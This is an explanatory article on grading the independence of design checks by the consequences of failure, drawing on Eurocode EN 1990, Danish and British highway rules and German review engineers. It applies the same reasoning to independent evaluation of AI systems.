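# Matching the independence of checks to the consequences of AI decisions

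## What is an independent check, and why tie it to the stakes?

In an independent check, someone who did not produce a piece of work examines it for errors. Structural engineers let designers check some structures themselves and send others to an outside firm, depending partly on how much harm a collapse would do.

*EN 1990* (2002), the head standard of the Eurocodes (Europe's common rules for structural design), has an advisory annex on who should check a building's calculations, drawings and specifications for mistakes before construction. The designer may check the design of a farm storage building that people rarely enter, but a different organisation should check the design of a concert hall for two thousand people. For an office building, which falls between the two, the annex recommends a check by people other than the designer, under the designing firm's own procedures.

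### Three tiers of checker

A checker is the person, team, organisation or program that examines work to find errors in it. In a self-check, the person or team that produced the work goes over it again. In an internal independent check, people in the same organisation who took no part in producing the work examine it. In a third-party check, a separate organisation does. Each of these kinds of check is a tier, and each tier is more independent of the author than the one before it.

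A self-check takes little effort, and nobody knows the work better than its author. But an engineer who misread a soil report on Monday will probably misread it the same way on Friday. This problem is called dependence, the tendency of a checker to miss the same errors as the author or an earlier checker. The engineer's colleagues did not misread the report, but they may use the same spreadsheet template or defer to the same senior partner. An outside firm shares neither the template nor the partner, but it starts with no knowledge of the job.

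### Five kinds of independence

A checker can be independent in some ways and not in others, though people often use the word as if it were all or nothing. The US National Academies call independence the most misunderstood feature of independent verification and validation (IV&V), the software engineer's term for an outside check, and assess it along separate dimensions. *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page, lists the usual three dimensions, under which the checking body should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Dividing independence slightly further, into five dimensions, helps when comparing buildings with AI systems.

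The checker can be a different person from the designer, which removes the designer's attachment to the work and some of their blind spots. The checker can belong to a different team, because a reviewer who shares the designer's manager and deadline has reasons to approve the design too easily and has probably absorbed the designer's assumptions in meetings. The checker can also work for a different firm, one that earns nothing from the design itself.

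Independence also depends on who appoints and pays the checker, because an outside firm that the designer picks and pays still has a reason to please the designer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and audit jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and proposes that the administrator of a separate fund, not the developer, select, assign and pay the checkers.

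Last, the checker can use a different method or model, such as other software, a hand calculation, or a physical test. NASA reports that people found software issues well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the space station, even with the agency's best engineers involved, and that new tools and perspectives bring such issues to light.

*Design risk management*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), describes a designer who submitted a design for a 1.8-metre brick retaining wall, topped by a parapet, to the client's technical acceptance authority. This was an approving authority, a body that must accept a design, a check or a choice of checker before work proceeds. It queried the design because the wall looked too slender. The designer replied that a computer package had given a factor of safety above two against overturning and sliding. Investigators then found wrongly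 entered parameters and dangerous assumptions.

Suppose the designer had first hired an outside firm, and the firm had loaded the same input file into the same package. That would have been a third-party check, with a different person, team and employer, but without an independent payer or method. The package would have printed the same reassuring number. People whom the designer had neither chosen nor paid caught the error with a much cruder test, by judging whether the wall looked thick enough.

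The tiers specify who employs the checker, but not who pays or how the checker works. If a rule requires only that the checker be a "third party", the check can formally rank at the top of the scale and still repeat the author's mistake.

### Gross errors, and why bigger margins are a poor defence

Engineers already build in margins to cover ordinary variation, such as a heavy winter or a weak batch of steel. With the recommended values in *EN 1990*, a designer multiplies unfavourable permanent loads by 1.35 and variable ones, such as snow or crowds, by 1.5. Other factors reduce the assumed strength of materials.

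A gross error is a human mistake or omission. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, a chapter of course notes from Aalborg University, defines it as a major or fundamental mistake in planning, design, analysis, construction, use or maintenance that could cause failure. It is a discrete event that changes which probability model applies, so it should not be treated as an extreme value in the original model.

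The notes illustrate this with a simple steel structure. Its strength averages 380 newtons per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 25. The stress from its loads averages 230, with a standard deviation of 43. Engineers summarise the safety of such a structure in a reliability index, written β, which here counts how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero:

β = (380 − 230) / √(25² + 43²) ≈ 3.02

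That corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. Now someone on site uses a lower grade of steel, with an average strength of 280. β drops to about 1.00, and the structure fails with a probability of 0.16, or roughly one in six. The designer's calculation still gives 3.02. (The notes tell readers to pay little attention to the exact numbers, which rest on arbitrary assumptions.)

A bigger margin would have helped somewhat. Making the structure in the same example ten per cent stronger cuts the failure rate of the correctly built version more than tenfold, to roughly one in 9,000, but the version with the wrong steel still fails about one time in sixteen. Wrong steel is also a mild mistake. Other examples in the notes include using 20-millimetre reinforcing bars in place of 40-millimetre ones, which leaves a quarter of the steel area, and reading kilograms as newtons, which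 understates a load almost tenfold. A factor of 1.5 cannot absorb either mistake. If the designer never thinks of a particular way of failing, such as a beam buckling sideways and twisting, extra bending strength may do nothing to prevent it.

The same notes model the choice between margins and error control in terms of cost, assuming that a failure costs twenty times as much as the structure. The best strength is the one that minimises expected total cost. If quality control keeps the frequency of gross errors below 2%, the best strength hardly changes, however large the errors. At 5%, it rises markedly for errors of moderate size. Yet ignoring gross errors when choosing the strength changes the expected cost by at most 15%. This is one model with chosen parameters, and the notes include caveats about how far it generalises. Their practical conclusion is that engineers can usually treat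 setting margins and deciding how much to spend on catching errors as separate problems, and that relatively more money should go to control, inspection and checking.

According to the notes, slightly larger safety factors could not have prevented most structural failures. They cite a study of 120 building failures in which inexperience was behind more than 60%. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021) also attributes the great majority of failures to human error, which safety factors by their nature do not cover. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who both helped draft the code *EN 1990*, write in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that actual failure rates depend mainly on human errors.

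These records include only the structures that fell down, not the many that survived a freak storm because of their margins. They show that most of what still goes wrong with today's margins in place is somebody's mistake, which is not evidence that margins are useless.

The Eurocodes acknowledge this limit. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the older standard, warns that β does not necessarily indicate how often structures actually fail, because the method leaves out human error. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the revision, explained the replacement to engineers in *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (2025). It says designers should take measures to avoid gross human errors, and a note to that clause adds that the document "does not make allowance for gross human errors". An annex on the management of design and construction gives guidance on these measures,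 which include design checking. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the current British edition, also assumes adequate control and supervision. The calculated safety of a structure therefore presupposes that somebody is looking for mistakes, and safety factors do not compensate for a lack of checking.

### Why not check everything from outside?

Outside checks cost money, delay the work, and take up experienced engineers' time. The last may matter most. If inexperience causes most gross errors, a checker who has just graduated will not catch many of them, and the engineers who would catch them have their own designs to finish.

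The trade-off fits in one line. Let p be the probability that a design contains an error that would bring the structure down, c the catch rate (the share of the errors present that the check finds), L the loss from a failure, and K the cost of the check, including any corrections. The check pays for itself when

p × c × L > K

Suppose p is one in a hundred and c is one half. If losing the farm store and its contents would cost €200,000, a check is worth at most €1,000. If a collapse at the concert hall would do €200 million of harm, counting deaths in whatever way the public accepts, a check is worth up to €1 million. On these illustrative figures, a €20,000 outside check would be well worth buying for the hall but not for the store. The same arithmetic applies to moving up a tier, except that the catch rate is then only the extra share of errors that the more independent checker finds, and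 the benefit is weighed against the extra cost. Whatever the stakes, a more expensive checker adds nothing if the cheaper one would have found the same errors.

People can judge L better in advance than the other terms in that line. A client knows roughly how many people will sit in the hall, but nobody knows whether the designer has made a mistake or whether the checker will notice it. This is a good practical reason to grade checks by consequence. However, if the grade depends only on crowd size, a simple grandstand and a highly novel one get the same checks.

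Engineers and software specialists openly accept the economic case for matching checks to the stakes. Under the new Eurocode's clause on reliability, as Formichi describes it, designers weigh the consequences of failure and public aversion to it alongside the expense of reducing the risk. Calgaro and Gulvanessian note that bridges already get more design supervision and inspection than buildings, and describe the aim as a socio-economic optimisation of resources. The National Academies advise widening the scope of independent checking, regardless of its cost, where an undiscovered error would be very costly. They also observe that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut checking in those cases. If the people running a project decide how much checking to do, they may therefore do the least where it is needed most, which is an argument for writing the grades down as rules beforehand.

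### From buildings to AI

Organisations that build and use AI also have to choose who should look for their mistakes. The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer puts it to use. If a school runs a tutoring program made by a software company, the company is the developer and the school is the deployer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as an empirical assessment of an AI model or system to establish its safety properties, capabilities and risks. Evaluators may run standard sets of test questions or deliberately attack the system to see how it fails. A deployment review is the decision on whether and how an AI system may be used, based on evaluations and other evidence.

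An evaluation is a check on a model, but it can contain gross errors of its own, such as a scoring program that counts wrong answers as right. A second checker can look for those errors. The same tiers of independence apply to evaluations, since the tester can be the team that trained the model, a separate team at the same company, or an outside organisation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams usually assess frontier models, with third parties brought in where appropriate to confirm results or to add expertise and independence of method. Public rules also rely more often on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in 30, with some provisions offering both.

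A structural engineer checking a concert hall can usually redo the calculations alone, given the drawings, specifications and site data. An AI evaluator needs the model itself and the computing power to run it, and often the developer or another institution controls both. Without that access, an evaluator who works for a different employer can offer an opinion but cannot do the check. In a joint testing exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, along with freedom of judgement and the means to continue over time.

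Engineers have a design checked by someone more independent when a mistake in it would do more harm. Could developers, deployers and regulators check AI evaluations and deployment reviews the same way, and would the more independent checkers catch enough additional errors to justify their cost?

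## How do the Eurocodes match the checker to the consequences of collapse?

A designer working to EN 1990 starts by grading the harm that a collapse would do. From that grade follow a target for calculated safety, a recommended checker for the design and a recommended inspector for the building work. The details are in Annex B, which takes up five pages of BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002). Its five tables combine into one:

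| | CC1 | CC2 | CC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of life if it fails | Low | Medium | High |
| Economic, social or environmental harm | Small or negligible | Considerable | Very great |
| Examples | Greenhouses, farm stores | Homes, offices | Grandstands, concert halls |
| Reliability class | RC1 | RC2 | RC3 |
| Minimum β over 50 years | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Multiplier on load factors (KFI) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
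| Design supervision level | DSL1: self-check | DSL2: other people, under the organisation's procedure | DSL3: a different organisation |
| Inspection level during construction | IL1: self-inspection | IL2: inspection under the organisation's procedures | IL3: third-party inspection |

CC stands for consequence class. A structure can be in CC3 because of the risk to life or because of the economic, social or environmental harm its failure would cause, so a pumping station that nobody enters would belong there if its loss cut off a city's water. A structure can be in CC1 only if it rates low on both kinds of harm.

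The rows have separate labels because the annex links them only loosely. A country or client may tie the supervision level to the reliability class, or may set it directly by the importance of the structure. The annex gives the example of lighting poles and masts, which a designer might put in RC1 to save money but still have checked and inspected at a higher level. This makes sense for mass-produced poles, since a little steel saved on each one adds up and one careful check covers the whole run. Parts of a structure can also be in a higher or lower class than the whole.

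Most uses of the annex are more routine. *SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2019), a design study for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, puts a steel structure in CC2 because the expected consequences of a failure were medium. That class set the KFI at 1.0 and also affected the design supervision and the inspections. The study takes its quality requirements for welding, bolting and assembly from a separate standard, EN 1090.

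### What β measures

In the earlier steel example, a β of 3.02 corresponded to a failure probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. If the margin between strength and load follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the conversion is

Pf = Φ(−β)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For β = 3.8, the failure probability is the share of the curve more than 3.8 standard deviations below the average. When the margin follows another distribution, engineers calculate Pf first and then solve the formula for the equivalent β.

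Over fifty years, the annex's minimum values correspond to these probabilities:

- RC1, β = 3.3: about 5 in 10,000
- RC2, β = 3.8: about 7 in 100,000
- RC3, β = 4.3: about 9 in a million

Each extra half point on β makes failure roughly seven or eight times less likely on paper.

The annex also lists one-year values of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. They look stricter, but they describe much the same safety over a shorter period. If the worst load in each year is independent of the worst load in every other year, the index for n years follows from the index for one year:

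Φ(βₙ) = [Φ(β₁)]ⁿ

For an office building, a one-year β of 4.7 means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. Over fifty years, that adds up to about 6.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to a β of 3.8, so a β is of little use without the period it covers.

The reliability of actual designs varies widely around the target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode under wind, snow and other loads. Countries can choose among three formulas for combining loads, and the average β values under these formulas, weighted by how common each case is, were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, against the target of 3.8. Under the formula with the highest average, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5 in individual cases, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about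 8 in 1,000 down to 3 in a million. These designs all used the same load factors, yet their range in β is twice the gap between the targets for a greenhouse and a grandstand. Köhler and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend on their assumptions, and they know of no reports of higher failure rates under any of the three formulas.

They also showed that separate factors for wind, snow and other variable loads would roughly halve the standard deviation of β, from 0.46 to 0.24, but the factor for snow would rise from 1.5 to 2.35. Formichi quotes the background report's reasons for caution about such a large change. The theory is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Most of the Eurocodes' factors come more from decades of building practice than from statistics, and committees use β mainly to compare designs and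 adjust those factors.

These probabilities exclude gross errors, so β would be the same even if the designer skipped the check. The annex gives a β for each reliability class but doesn't estimate what share of errors each supervision level catches. A concert hall's β of 4.3 therefore can't be used to work out how much safer the hall becomes when an outside firm checks it.

### A heavier load or a stricter check

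Annex B offers two ways to make a concert hall safer than an office. One is to design it for heavier loads by applying the multiplier KFI to the usual safety factors on unfavourable loads. In RC3, this raises the factor on permanent loads from 1.35 to about 1.49 and the factor on variable loads from 1.5 to 1.65. In RC1, it lowers them to about 1.22 and 1.35.

Making a structure ten per cent stronger is about enough to move it up one class on paper. In a simple model with lognormal load and strength and a combined uncertainty of 20%, it adds ln(1.1) ÷ 0.2, or about 0.5, to β, which is the gap between neighbouring classes.

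The other way is closer supervision and inspection. According to a note under the KFI table, designers should normally prefer the annex's other measures to KFI, especially for RC3. The note gives no reason, but KFI does very little about gross errors, while the annex's stated aim for its quality controls is to eliminate failures due to gross errors and secure the strength that the design assumes.

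Suppose, for illustration, that one office building in a thousand contains a design mistake that will make it collapse within fifty years. Out of 100,000 such buildings, about 7 would collapse because of ordinary variation in loads and materials, and 100 because of mistakes. Raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 would save about 6 of these 107 buildings, while a check that caught half of the mistakes would save 50. If fatal mistakes were a thousand times rarer, the extra strength would save more buildings than the check, so the preference for checking depends on a belief about how often designers make such mistakes.

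Under the annex, a country can also classify designers and checkers by competence and experience. A designer can study the loads in more detail, or the structure's operators can restrict them, for instance by limiting the number of spectators on a stand.

Another provision lets the designer reduce the safety factor on the strength of a material or member if inspectors work to a stricter level than the table recommends, which can save some material. The annex treats the stricter inspection as compensation that keeps reliability at the same level. This is reasonable for ordinary variation, because close inspection keeps dimensions and materials nearer to what the designer assumed. It would be unwise if the main danger were a mistake in the drawings, because an inspector on site might make sure the builders followed them.

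### Advice in one country, a rule in another

Annex B is informative, or advisory, so designers can comply with EN 1990 without following it unless national rules or the contract require them to. Countries set such rules in national annexes, and some industries have separate schemes. British highway authorities, for example, use their own categories to grade the checks on bridges.

Dansk Standard's *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024), the national annex for work under the Danish building regulations, makes Annex B compulsory and rewrites much of it. It also defines the classes more precisely. A building that people regularly occupy goes into CC3 if its top floor is more than 12 metres above the ground. A five-storey office block with 3.2-metre storeys is therefore in CC3, although the original annex uses an office building as its example of CC2.

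The Danish checks are cumulative. The designer must always do a self-check. For structures outside the building regulations, the further requirements are as follows:

- CC1 needs nothing more.
- In CC2, somebody who took no part in designing the load-bearing structure must check the design basis, which includes the assumed loads, the materials and the way the structure works. Someone who only worked on a different part of the structure may check the rest.
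- In CC3, a person who took no part in the structural design must check everything, but may belong to the same organisation.
- For the most serious cases in CC3, a third party must check the design as well. These include grandstands, hospitals with more than five storeys and occupied buildings with more than fifteen.

Buildings under the regulations follow the same four steps, which are called construction classes. The third party never replaces the independent colleague, so a Danish grandstand gets three checks, whereas the original annex lists only the outside one. Dansk Standard also requires all checkers except designers checking their own work to record their method, scope and results. Every design document must identify who prepared it and who checked it.

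The Danish definition of a third party is stricter too. EN 1990 requires only that the checker come from a different organisation than the designer. In Denmark, the checker may have no direct or indirect financial or organisational connection with the people and organisations that took part in the design. A sister company of the design firm could therefore qualify under EN 1990 but not under the Danish definition. Neither definition requires the checker to use a different method.

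Denmark also departs from the original annex on safety margins. It applies a KFI of 1.1 to CC3 on top of the stricter checks, and it drops the provision that lets designers use less material if inspection is better. Its minimum β for CC3 is 4.7 for one year, the same as the original annex recommends for an ordinary office. However, the Danish values assume an extreme-value distribution for variable loads, while the committee that set the original targets generally used the normal distribution for simplicity. The same hall would therefore have a different calculated β under each. On paper, the Danish minimum allows a concert hall a failure probability thirteen times as high as the original annex does, but this is little evidence of which country's halls are safer.

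Even with a binding annex, someone has to decide which class a building belongs in. Dansk Standard's guidance document *Consequences classes for building structures* (2021) reports that designers and the officials handling building cases had been unsure where to place structures. Because everything else in the scheme depends on the class, a design team that puts a hall in CC2 instead of CC3 both lowers the design loads and removes the outside checker.

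### The second generation

The revised Eurocodes keep CC1 to CC3 and add a class at each end. CC0 covers non-structural elements such as partitions and suspended ceilings, for which, Formichi explains, designers may use either the Eurocodes or other provisions. CC4 is for structures whose failure would have extreme consequences, such as dams and nuclear power stations, and the Eurocodes do not fully cover it. The 2002 annex left anything above RC3 to individual consideration, so CC4 mainly gives a name to structures that already needed special treatment.

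The new Annex B has four separate scales: design quality, design checking, quality of execution and inspection during execution. Design quality covers the designer's qualifications and experience, which the 2002 annex mentioned only as an optional extra. Giving it its own scale makes sense if inexperience is behind most building failures, as the study of 120 of them found. A good checker can catch an inexperienced designer's mistakes, but preventing them may be cheaper.

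The annex remains advisory. Formichi presents it as guidance for the people who write national annexes, to be implemented through each country's legal system. In BSI's 2026 edition, each country may decide whether to apply the annex at all, and the clause on design checking leaves a further choice to each country. Whether a designer may continue to check a farm store alone will therefore depend on the country.

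The two generations of Eurocodes currently overlap. LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory, lists 18 March 2026 as the publication date of the amended standard for new structures and of a companion part on assessing existing ones. National standards bodies must adopt the amended standard by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by March 2028. In the United Kingdom, BSI will withdraw the first generation on 30 March 2028. Until then, the older documents apply there by default, though an authority or a project specification can call for the new ones. Engineers may mix the two generations, with care, provided the result is at least as reliable as the first generation requires.

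For foundations, retaining walls and other ground works, the committee went beyond grading by consequence alone. Estaire, Arroyo and colleagues (2019), in *Tomorrow’s geotechnical toolbox*, describe the scheme in the 2018 drafts, where engineers grade the complexity of the ground as well as the consequences of failure. The two grades together give a geotechnical category from 1 to 3:

| | Lower complexity | Normal complexity | Higher complexity |
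|---|---|---|---|
| CC3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| CC2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| CC1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ground counts as lower complexity only if it meets every condition on a list that includes uniform soil, negligible uncertainty and well-established design methods. A single serious difficulty, such as complex geology or high sensitivity to groundwater, is enough to put it in the top grade. The category then sets the minimum for the designer's qualifications, the ground investigation, the validation of calculation models, the design check and the inspection.

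The category in this scheme depends on the ground as well as the consequences of collapse. A CC3 structure on simple, familiar ground stays in category 2, and a CC2 structure on difficult ground moves up to category 3. Under the drafts, engineers were also to review the complexity grade at every stage of design and construction. If a late borehole under an office block revealed soft clay instead of the expected gravel, the job could move up a category with the design half finished, and the minimum level of checking would have to rise too.

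## Who appoints the checker, and what must the checker do?

The Eurocodes recommend that an outside organisation check the riskiest designs, but they don't specify who chooses it or whether it must do its own calculations. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a standard that engineers call CG 300, covers both points. It describes how a designer gets permission to build a bridge, retaining wall or sign gantry and how the structure is then opened to the public. National Highways runs England's motorways and major A-roads, and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use the same document. Most highway authorities also use it, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*, though each may have its own guidance on how and when to apply the process.

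The details below come from version 0.2.1 of CG 300, dated February 2025, which is no longer in force. National Highways' *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges index* (2025) still listed it as current at the end of April 2025. Standards for Highways' *Document updates* dates a rewrite of the associated contract manual to September 2025, and a list from Standards for Highways includes CG 300 among 52 design documents amended to match. The related part of the contract manual covers minor structures, such as lighting columns and camera masts, so the amendment does not suggest new rules for large bridges. An engineer on a live project should still work from the current text.

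### Four collapses and a committee

Between 1969 and 1971, four large steel bridges collapsed during construction, in Vienna, Milford Haven in Wales, Melbourne and Koblenz. The Melbourne collapse killed 35 people. The British government set up a committee of inquiry under Alec Merrison, a physicist, and the transport ministry then changed its procedures in three ways, according to National Highways. The ministry would continue to examine a bridge's design criteria and methods, but not the computations. It would require a certificate that somebody independent had checked the design and the computations. Designers of all but minor structures would also need approval in principle, an early agreement on the type of bridge, its materials and the methods of analysis.

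This divided the work by kind of mistake. Judging whether a designer has chosen sensible loads and a suitable method takes experience, but a few officials can do it for many bridges. Redoing the calculations takes far more engineers, and the checker did that job. Neither review can replace the other, because a bridge is still unsafe if its calculations are faultless but use the wrong load.

A half-built bridge can also carry its weight differently from a finished one. A deck that will eventually rest on two piers may stick out from one of them for weeks, with its far end unsupported. A 1974 standard therefore covered independent checks of erection methods and temporary works, such as props and supporting frames, on major structures. *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), from National Highways' predecessor, the Highways Agency, merged that standard with the procedures for bridges,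 tunnels and lighting columns. The 2002 edition already had the four categories of the 2025 version. It also warned that quality assurance, which records good management practice, could supplement technical approval but not replace it.

### Four categories

The designer proposes a category from 0 to 3. The technical approval authority, which acts for the organisation responsible for the road, has to agree to it. For bridges and retaining walls, the main limits are:

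| Category | Bridges | Retaining walls, by height of earth held back | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m | More than 1.5 m, under 2.5 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 1 | Single span from 5 m to under 20 m, skew under 25° | 2.5 m to under 7 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | 7 m to under 14 m | A separate team, which may be in the same organisation |
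| 3 | Any span over 50 m, skew over 45°, or another listed feature | 14 m or more | A separate organisation that the authority accepts |

Skew is the angle by which a bridge departs from a square crossing. The limits are a starting point, and the authority may move a structure to a higher or lower category after considering the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the structure's whole-life cost. Only structures that fully follow the published standards can be in Categories 0 and 1.

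The lowest category is stricter than the lowest design supervision level in the Eurocodes, which is a self-check. Even a 4-metre bridge over a ditch needs a second engineer to check the design if it carries a British trunk road. That engineer may be a close colleague of the designer, so the check falls somewhere between a self-check and an internal independent check.

A structure falls into category 3 if it is complex and needs sophisticated analysis, or if it has any one of fifteen features. These include novel design, difficult foundations, suspension systems and critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect. High structural redundancy, meaning more members or supports than the structure needs to stand up, is also on the list. Redundancy usually makes a collapse less likely, since other members can take over if one fails, but it also makes the forces harder to calculate, because they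 depend on how stiff each part is relative to the others.

CG 300 therefore grades structures by how easily a designer could get them wrong, as well as by how much harm a failure would do. A long span over a motorway mostly increases the harm from a failure, while novelty and redundancy increase the probability of a serious error. The Eurocode scheme for foundations grades ground complexity for a similar reason.

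### The same bridge in different categories

For example, a road bridge that has a single 12-metre span, crosses a stream at right angles and follows every standard belongs in category 1. The designer needs approval in principle, unless the authority agrees that this step would add nothing. Another engineer then checks the design, including the drawings and the schedules that specify how to bend each reinforcing bar.

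If the designer wants to use a new kind of concrete that the standards do not cover, that is a departure, as breaking a standard would be. The designer must ask the authority to review the bridge's category, and the bridge will typically move to category 2. If the authority judges that the departure has little or no structural effect, the bridge can stay in category 1 with an amendment to its approval in principle. The wording of the Highways Agency's 2002 standard was slightly firmer and treated staying in category 1 as an exception.

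A 35-metre span would be in category 2 even without a departure, because it is too long for category 1 and has none of the features of category 3. A team that took no part in the design has to check it, but that team may belong to the same organisation as the designers. A 60-metre span exceeds the 50-metre limit, so a separate organisation has to check it.

Changes other than added length can also move the bridge into a higher category, even if the same number of people cross it. At a skew of 30°, the original 12-metre bridge would be in category 2, and at 50° it would be in category 3. A movable span would also put it in category 3, as would a deck of post-tensioned concrete, in which builders tighten steel cables after the concrete has hardened.

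Another reason to check the design of hidden parts more strictly is that later inspections are unlikely to reveal a problem. If a design mistake makes an exposed beam crack, an inspector may notice before the beam fails. But cables inside a concrete deck can corrode without any visible sign. In 1985, such corrosion caused a post-tensioned bridge at Ynys-y-Gwas in Wales to collapse without warning.

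The lists do not include traffic. A 12-metre bridge carrying a busy motorway and one carrying a quiet link road both start in category 1, and the authority has to decide whether to move the first to a higher category. Span is easy to measure and increases with both difficulty and potential harm, but it is a rough guide to either.

A structure in a low category can also contain a dangerous mistake. If the slender 1.8-metre brick wall in the Institution of Civil Engineers' example held back earth to its full height beside a trunk road, it would be in category 0. The designer would not need approval in principle, and the checker could come from the design team. However, National Highways requires designers to send the authority a general arrangement drawing with the certificates for category 0 structures, and that drawing would at least show how thin the wall was.

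The check category for temporary works depends more directly on the public's exposure. If the works could affect a road, a railway or any other place open to the public, they belong in category 2 or 3 unless the authority agrees that the risk is relatively minor. A tower that props up a small bridge over live traffic for one weekend may therefore get a stricter check than the bridge itself. Where the public is not exposed, temporary works that could damage the permanent structure take that structure's category. If they could harm only the main contractor's workforce and property, the contractor's procedures determine the category.

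### Two models and no shared calculations

The designer proposes both the category and the checker. For category 3, the authority decides whether to accept the proposed organisation based on its relevant experience and competence. These criteria reveal little about how closely the checker is tied to the designer. The category 3 clause requires only a "separate organisation" and lacks the Danish ban on financial connections, so it is up to the authority to object to a sister company.

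Before detailed design begins, the designer writes the approval in principle, which records the criteria for the job, including the loads, standards, ground conditions and methods of analysis. The checker must agree to it before the designer submits it to the authority, which signs last. The designer leaves out calculations and detailed drawings, and the authority will not review them if they are included, which preserves the division of labour from the 1970s. If the design later deviates from the agreed criteria, the approval is invalid until the authority agrees to a revision. The approval also expires after three years if construction has not started.

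Clause 2.74 is the most demanding rule on how the checker works. The checker's models and analysis must be independent of the designer's, and the checker and designer may not exchange calculation sheets or similar work. The clause does not distinguish between categories. The two may work in parallel and consult each other to make sure their results are comparable.

Suppose the designer of the 60-metre bridge models the deck as a grid of beams and calculates a maximum bending moment of 20,000 kilonewton-metres. The checker starts from the drawings and the agreed criteria, uses a computer model that divides the deck into thousands of small elements, and gets 26,000. A gap that large probably means at least one of them has made a mistake. They compare their assumptions and find that the designer left out the weight of the road surfacing.

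A checker who had read through the designer's calculations might have missed this, because every line could be correct even with a load left out. A checker who starts again has to list the loads, and on a road bridge would probably include the load from the road. The clause would also have stopped a checker from reusing the designer's input file for the brick retaining wall.

The check is still not fully independent of the design. The designer and the checker may use the same method of analysis, and clause 2.74 does not stop them from using the same commercial program. Each must ensure that any program it uses is accurate and suitable for the job, but it is hard to rule out a bug that nobody has found yet. They may also compare results, and a checker whose answer differs from that of a well-known design firm may be tempted to adjust the model until the two agree.

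A bigger problem is that both sides start from the same approval in principle. If it gives the wrong soil strength, both models will contain the error and may still agree to within a few per cent. CG 300 provides some protection by requiring the checker to agree to the document at the start and report anything in it that needs to change, and the authority to appraise the ground conditions and site investigations. But they are reading a document together, and the main advantage of clause 2.74 comes from working separately.

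For factory-made products with an official conformity mark, the approval procedures cover installation but not manufacture. If a marked product is used as intended, the designer confirms that its declared performance is good enough for the job, and nobody may add further requirements. Checkers therefore rely on whoever tested the product. If the product is used for another purpose, the full procedures apply.

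### Disagreements, signatures and responsibility

Designers and checkers can usually settle a difference by finding the mistake. If they cannot, they must immediately notify the authority, which is responsible for resolving the disagreement. This keeps the designer from overruling the checker. In category 3, the authority must also agree to the choice of checker, so the designer cannot quietly replace a difficult one. For some structures, the authority also meets with both sides to discuss their findings before it accepts any certificates.

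In the certificates, each organisation declares that it has finished its work and used due professional skill and care. A team leader and a senior representative sign for the organisation. Under National Highways' rules, construction may not begin until the authority has formally accepted the design certificates. A checker can therefore delay the job by refusing to sign, although the authority holds the formal power to stop it.

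A second stop comes before opening. The public may not use a structure until the authority has accepted a certificate, signed by the contractor and a works examiner, that the structure complies with the agreed documents. The works examiner is an organisation that independently examines the construction. The authority can accept an interim certificate so that a road can open while the contractor finishes the paperwork, such as drawings of the structure as built. If a design change during construction affects the structure, the works examiner has to tell the authority, and the signatories have to revise their certificates.

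The designer remains responsible for the accuracy of the design, and the checker for the accuracy of the check, even after the authority has accepted both. One organisation must also take responsibility for the whole design, including any parts that other firms produced. If one firm designs the deck and another the foundations, that organisation must answer for whether the foundations can carry the deck. One organisation must likewise take responsibility for the whole check.

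Under these rules, designers have no legal excuse for relying on the checker, but a designer in a hurry may still take a little less care because somebody else will check the work.

### Germany's review engineers and Singapore's accredited checkers

In Germany, checking a building's structure is a public function carried out by private engineers. A review engineer, or *Prüfingenieur*, is an experienced structural engineer individually recognised by a state government. In the traditional arrangement, which goes back to Prussia in the 1920s, the building authority commissions the review engineer for a project. The engineer then acts as a trustee of the public administration and has a duty to the authority, not to the designer.

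The building's owner ultimately pays, but an official scale sets the fee based on the structure's value and difficulty, so review engineers cannot win work by offering a cheaper and quicker check. They also may not review any project that they or their colleagues helped design or build.

German rules grade buildings by size and difficulty, much as CG 300 does for bridges. The sixteen states make their own building law by adapting a model code. Under that code, a building generally needs an official check of its structural calculations if its highest occupied floor is more than 7 metres above the ground. For many lower buildings, the need for a check depends on a list of criteria. Difficult soil, prestressed concrete, or walls that do not continue straight down to the foundations can each trigger one. Small houses are exempt.

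A German review engineer, unlike a British checker, works with the designer's calculations. The engineer must establish that they are complete and correct, and often runs comparison calculations for the important parts. The engineer also inspects the construction work. If the structural check is missing or a serious defect is found, the building authority can prevent construction from starting or order it to stop.

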